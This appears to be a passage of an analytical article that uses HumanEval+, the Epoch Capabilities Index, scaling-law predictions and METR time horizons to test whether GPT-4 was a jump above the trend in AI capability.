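1. ChatGPT reads a correct solution and proposes inputs that might expose mistakes.
2. A program makes many small changes to these inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
3. The model's code and the correct solution both run on every input, and the code fails if the results differ.

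Across 26 models, the largest drop in scores on the new tests ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. The new tests also changed the ranking. Two open 34-billion-parameter models tuned for programming were no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on the stricter ones. Some of HumanEval's reference solutions were also wrong.

If the stricter tests lowered GPT-3.5's score of 48.1% and GPT-4's score of 67.0% by the same proportion, somewhere between 19.3% and 28.9%, GPT-4's lead would shrink from 19 points to between 13 and 15. This is only an illustration, because different models can lose different amounts, but it suggests that weak tests alone are unlikely to have produced most of the lead. HumanEval+ doesn't address memorisation, because it uses the same problems and a correct solution remembered from the training data would also pass the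 new tests. Researchers still use it. For example, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) relies on the extra tests to catch subtle errors.

The version of GPT-4 tested can matter as much as the number of tests. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* lists GPT-4 at 82% on HumanEval and notes that published results are inconsistent. OpenAI reported 67.0% for the model before tuning with human feedback, which may explain part of the difference. This 15-point gap is almost as large as GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's table, so comparing a later GPT-4 score with GPT-3.5's old 48.1% would greatly exaggerate the gain.

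### Predicting agent scores from other scores

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) starts from GPT-4's results on standard benchmarks such as MMLU and HumanEval and compares them with its results on agent tasks, which require a model to take a series of actions over many rounds.

They first looked for patterns in the scores of 77 open models from 21 families (models that one developer trained in a similar way at different sizes). Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a few weighted sums of the scores contain most of the information. One sum, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Three sums together accounted for about 97%, and the third mostly reflected programming.

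They then used two relationships:

capability = θ · log(compute) + ν

score on a new task = S-curve of (β · capability + α)

Capability means the weighted sums. The constants α and β are the same for all models, but θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more out of their compute than others. For example, ten times more compute raised the general capability measure by 0.52 in Meta's Llama 2 family but by 0.13 in its older OPT family.

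To test the method on agents, the researchers fitted the second relationship to weaker models and used it to predict the scores of the strongest ones. They held out GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 on the AgentBench benchmark, and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The typical error, calculated from the published squared errors, was about 1.5 points out of 100 on AgentBench and 6 on AgentBoard. The predictions depended heavily on programming, since HumanEval had the largest weight for both benchmarks.

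GPT-4 was therefore about as good an agent as its other scores implied, which is evidence that its abilities were consistent with each other. This doesn't show that compute predicted how good GPT-4 would be. The researchers had no compute figure for it, so they skipped the first relationship and put GPT-4's own benchmark scores into the second. Their prediction would have been the same if OpenAI had used ten times more or ten times less compute to get those scores. A model far above the compute trend on everything could therefore pass this test as easily as one on the trend.

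The charts can be misleading because their horizontal axis is in FLOP. The axis shows how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match each model's capability, so GPT-4's position reflects its benchmark scores rather than its actual training compute.

The result is weak evidence against memorisation. If GPT-4's HumanEval score had come mostly from memory, and the weaker models had memorised less, the method should have predicted much better agent performance than GPT-4 achieved. Ruan and colleagues caution that their method does not account for benchmark questions in the training data, and the weaker models may have seen them too.

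## What later capability measures say about GPT-4

MMLU and HumanEval can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down after GPT-4, because newer models soon reached the top of both scales. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o3 at 93% on MMLU and o4-mini at 99% on HumanEval. Two newer measures cover a longer period. On Epoch's capabilities index, GPT-4 was about five points above the trend for its date. That is less than a year of progress, and the early scores behind the trend are very uncertain. On METR's time horizons, GPT-4 was roughly on trend.

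### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one number per model. It uses the same idea as exam boards that compare students who sat different papers. Every model gets a capability, and every benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores on it rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index on the same scale, and the ECI has the same form:

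expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's capability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 125.8, GPT-4's value, should score 40%, and a model at 150 should score 88%. Epoch's program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same tests, provided that other models' scores link those tests.

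The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and scales every other value accordingly.

The ECI calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so comparing the scores with either isn't circular. But the S-curve in the formula determines how far apart the models are. A ten-point gain always means the same change in log-odds on a given benchmark, though it may not mean the same gain in usefulness. When Epoch says progress sped up, it means progress on this scale.

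### GPT-4's year at the top

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ECI of 125.8. According to Epoch AI, it led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. No later model up to June 2026 kept the lead for more than 98 days, and the median lead was about seven weeks. The table shows some of the record-holders.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
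| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |

Between March 2023 and June 2024, the record rose by only 4.2 points, or about 3.3 points a year. Epoch's estimates for the later period are 14 to 15 points a year.

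The 352-day figure for GPT-4's lead is uncertain. Epoch ranks models by their best estimates, and Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by one point, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Epoch's table also has no ECI for an earlier GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI released in November 2023. If that model was better than the original, GPT-4 led for 237 days, still more than twice as long as any later model.

A year-long lead may not have been unusual at the time, either. An older set of Epoch AI scores, which goes back to December 2021, ranks GPT-3.5 first for 364 days, from March 2022 until GPT-4 replaced it, although Epoch considers it unlikely that any model before 2023 led for as long as GPT-4 did. GPT-3.5's score is very uncertain, but a long lead fits a period in which few companies released large models. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* likewise says that GPT-4's long lead may reflect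 both an exceptional model and weaker competition.

### Was GPT-4 early, or was everyone else slow?

A nearly flat record after March 2023 could mean that GPT-4 was above the trend when it was released. In that case, other developers should have kept improving at their usual pace and needed about a year to catch up. It could also mean that the whole field slowed down, in which case GPT-4 should be on a line through earlier models and its competitors should have improved more slowly than before.

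GPT-4's competitors don't seem to have slowed. In the older set of scores, Google's PaLM (April 2022) scores 114.6, Claude 2 (July 2023) scores 119.2 and Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) scores 126.6. The gain from PaLM to Claude 3 Opus is 6.3 points a year. A straight line between those two models reaches 120.5 in March 2023, so GPT-4 was 5.3 points above the line, or about ten months ahead of it.

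OpenAI's progress slowed after GPT-4. Its best score rose by 7.2 points in the year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but by only 2.5 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The evidence therefore fits the view that OpenAI was in the lead and ahead of schedule, then improved little while others caught up. However, this argument depends heavily on the PaLM score, which could easily be several points off.

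The slow period also depends on which version of GPT-4 is used as the starting point. OpenAI updated the model in June 2023, and Epoch scores that version at 121.7, about four points below the March version. Starting from 121.7 instead of 125.8, the climb to 130.0 in June 2024 is about 6.5 points a year, too fast to call a plateau.

It is unclear why the two versions' scores differ so much. The update may have made GPT-4 worse at some tasks, but the scores also come from partly different tests. Epoch couldn't get results for the March version on three harder benchmarks: the science test GPQA Diamond and two sets of mathematics problems. The uncertainty intervals overlap (121.4 to 133.4 for the March version and 118.4 to 125.2 for the June version), so the two versions may have been about equally capable.

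### What the scores before GPT-4 can show

To show that GPT-4 was a jump, one would need a reliable trend up to March 2023. Epoch leaves models from before 2023 out of its public index because too few of them have results on enough benchmarks. For its study of long-term trends, it lowered the minimum from four benchmark scores to three and added some of them back:

| Model | Release | ECI | Interval |
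|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104.0 | 82.3 to 109.5 |
| InstructGPT, a tuned GPT-3 | January 2022 | 104.6 | 80.0 to 111.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3 to 122.2 |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 111.0 | 89.9 to 116.4 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 114.6 | 98.9 to 118.8 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |

Most of these intervals span about 20 points or more, which is more than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Epoch AI advises caution with the scores from before 2023.

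The dates are also a problem, because the four models that held the record before GPT-4 all came out within 97 days. The record rose by 14.6 points during that time and by 7.2 over the following year. Extending the trend from those 97 days would put GPT-4 at more than 170 points, which is absurd. GPT-4's gain looks ordinary when measured from GPT-3.5, at 7.2 points a year, but fast when measured from PaLM, at almost 12.

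GPT-3.5's release date may also be misleading, because Epoch uses March 2022, when the first of several models with that name came out. If some of the results behind the score of 118.6 come from later versions, GPT-3.5 was less capable in March 2022 than the table implies, and the rise to GPT-4 was steeper. So we can't tell from the data before March 2023 whether GPT-4 was a jump.

### The acceleration in April 2024

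Epoch found a change of pace in the ECI but dates it to April 2024, more than a year after GPT-4's release. It started with scores for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept only the 17 that set a record. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, trying 5,000 possible break dates and choosing the one with the smallest squared errors.

The best-fitting date for the change in pace was 8 April 2024. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. The "90% acceleration" in Epoch's headline is the size of this speed-up, not the confidence in it.

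The evidence for a break is moderate. The BIC, which Epoch also used to look for bends in the compute trend, is 47.0 with the break and 50.4 for a single line (lower is better). When Epoch repeatedly drew random samples of the record-holders, the fit with the break had the lower BIC about 80% of the time. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times.

The interval for the date of the break runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. It starts three days after GPT-4's release, so it only barely excludes faster growth from GPT-4 onwards. Even that would make GPT-4 the start of faster progress rather than a jump in itself. Epoch's method can't detect a jump, because it requires the two lines to meet.

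In April 2026, Epoch AI tested the acceleration again by fitting eight types of curve to earlier data on four measures and checking how well each curve predicted the following six months. On the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, based on unusual programming tasks with only five attempts each, showed no acceleration.

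Epoch AI warns that the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the ECI record has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models, according to Epoch.

### Does the break depend on GPT-4's score?

If GPT-4's score was unusually high, it could make progress before April 2024 look slow and so exaggerate the acceleration. Nobody seems to have published a test of this. In its 2026 study, Epoch dropped one data point at a time to see whether a different type of curve would come out best, but it didn't report the result for GPT-4 separately.

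Epoch published the scores, though, so anyone can repeat the calculation. With all 17 record-holders, it reproduces Epoch's slopes almost exactly. The other rows show the results when the data change.

| Data | Date of the break | Points a year before | Points a year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 17 record-holders | April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| without GPT-4 | March 2024 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4 with the score of its June 2023 version | April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.8 |
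| Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 8.2 | 16.3 |

The last row corrects an apparent mistake in the older table, which lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 points in May 2024. The newer table lists the May version at 127.1 and a September version at 132.7, so the older table probably attached the later version's score to the earlier date. Without that score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet takes the record in June.

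None of these changes matters much. Leaving out GPT-4 even strengthens the case for a break, as the difference in BIC grows from about 3.5 to about 6. GPT-4 has little effect on the early slope because it is near the middle of the early period, between older models and those of early 2024, so its high score raises the line more than it tilts it. If the analysis started in March 2023, GPT-4 would be the first point, and a score four points too high would flatten the early trend considerably.

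In the repeated calculation, GPT-4 is 5.3 points above the line fitted to all 17 models, or about eight months ahead of the trend. Leaving GPT-4 out of the fit, so that its own score can't pull the line upwards, increases the distance to 6.2 points. But GPT-3.5 is 6.4 points above the line fitted to all 17 models, so GPT-4 wasn't further ahead of the trend than its predecessor.

### GPT-4 and other models of 2023 with known compute

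Epoch's newer table also lists training compute, so readers can compare GPT-4 with other models by compute instead of date. The figures for Meta's Llama models and for Falcon, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, are fairly solid because their developers published the details. Epoch labels its figure for GPT-4 "likely" and its figure for Claude 2 "speculative".

| Model | Release | Compute (FLOP) | ECI |
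|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 5.5e23 | 109.4 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 8.1e23 | 113.2 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.8e24 | 111.4 |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 3.9e24 | 119.4 |
| GPT-4, March version | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 125.8 |
| GPT-4, June version | June 2023 | 2.1e25 | 121.7 |

Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon each come in several sizes, so each family has its own slope. From the smallest to the largest model, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 points for Llama, 16 for Llama 2 and 10 for Falcon. Extending these lines to 2.1e25 FLOP gives scores of 129, 135 and 119. Both versions of GPT-4 score within that range. The two Llama lines probably overestimate the score, because 2.1e25 FLOP is 26 to 38 times the compute of the largest model in each family.

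The differences between developers are also large. Claude 2 and Falcon-180B used about the same compute, if the estimate for Claude 2 is right, but their scores are eight points apart. Falcon-180B used almost five times as much compute as Llama 2-70B and scored slightly lower. GPT-4 is not nearly far enough from the others to stand out against this much variation.

How good GPT-4 looks for its compute depends on which 2024 model it is compared with. Epoch estimates that Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral AI, used the same 2.1e25 FLOP as GPT-4. It came out 16 months later and scored 127.5, only 1.7 points above the March version of GPT-4, which makes GPT-4 look very good for its compute and date. But DeepSeek-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in May 2024, used about a twentieth of that compute and scored 124.5, slightly below GPT-4.

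### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, uses a scale with more natural units. It measures how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Horizons grow roughly exponentially, so a trend is usually given as a doubling time.

The following values come from METR's original set of tasks, as listed by Epoch AI:

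| Model | Release | Time horizon in minutes | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.15 | 0.07 to 0.25 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 2.5 to 9.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 8.6 | 4.2 to 16.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18.7 | 9.5 to 34.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 | 67 to 271 |

From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the horizon grew 36 times, and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 it grew 25 times. Epoch AI considers both gains consistent with the long-term trend. The gains convert to doubling times like this:

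doubling time = months between the releases / log₂(gain)

GPT-4 came 33.5 months after GPT-3, and its horizon was 36 times as long. That is 5.2 doublings, or one about every 6.5 months. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the doubling time was 6.2 months. METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months. Growth at that rate from GPT-3 would have given a horizon of 4.1 minutes in March 2023, and METR measured 5.4 minutes for GPT-4. The difference is well within the margin of error.

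However, the two intervals are wide enough that the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 could be anywhere from 10 to 139 times, and the doubling time anywhere from about five to ten months. GPT-3's horizon is also only nine seconds, and very few useful tasks are that short.

Progress after GPT-4 was also slower on this scale, but only slightly. The horizon grew by a factor of 3.5 by June 2024, doubling every 8.4 months. GPT-4 Turbo already had a longer estimated horizon than the original GPT-4 in November 2023. This gives some support to the idea that GPT-4 stayed at the top of the ECI for a year partly because GPT-4 Turbo's score is missing.

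*Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, uses a revised set of tasks. It gives GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.9, and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes. That makes the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 61-fold, instead of 25-fold on the old tasks. METR's March 2026 correction lowered some recent models' values by up to 20%, but even a 20% cut for GPT-5 would leave a 49-fold gain. If GPT-3's horizon were still 0.15 minutes on the new tasks, the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would fall to 23-fold, for a doubling time of 7.4 months. The step to GPT-4 would then be smaller than the step to GPT-5, whereas it was larger on the old tasks. METR now estimates that horizons have doubled every 196 days, or 6.4 months, since 2019, so GPT-4 would be slightly below a trend line drawn from GPT-3.

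### From GPT-3 to GPT-4 to GPT-5

Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on ordinary benchmarks. It chose different well-known tests for each step, favouring those on which the older model had scored poorly. Both steps look dramatic in that comparison, but large gains should be expected on such tests because they leave the most room for improvement.

The ECI gives a rough comparison on a single scale. GPT-3 has no score, but its tuned version, InstructGPT, scores 104.6. GPT-4 scores 21 points higher than InstructGPT, and GPT-5 scores 24 points higher than GPT-4. InstructGPT's score has a wide interval, so its gap to GPT-4 could be anywhere from 14 to 46 points. The gap between the original GPT-3 and GPT-4 may be larger than the gap from InstructGPT, since tuning probably helped InstructGPT on some tests.

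GPT-4 used about 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6e25 FLOP, about three times as much as GPT-4, with an interval from 2e25 to 2e26. Even at the top of that interval, GPT-5 would have used less than ten times GPT-4's compute. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 therefore took a far smaller increase in compute than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although the two were similar in size on the ECI.
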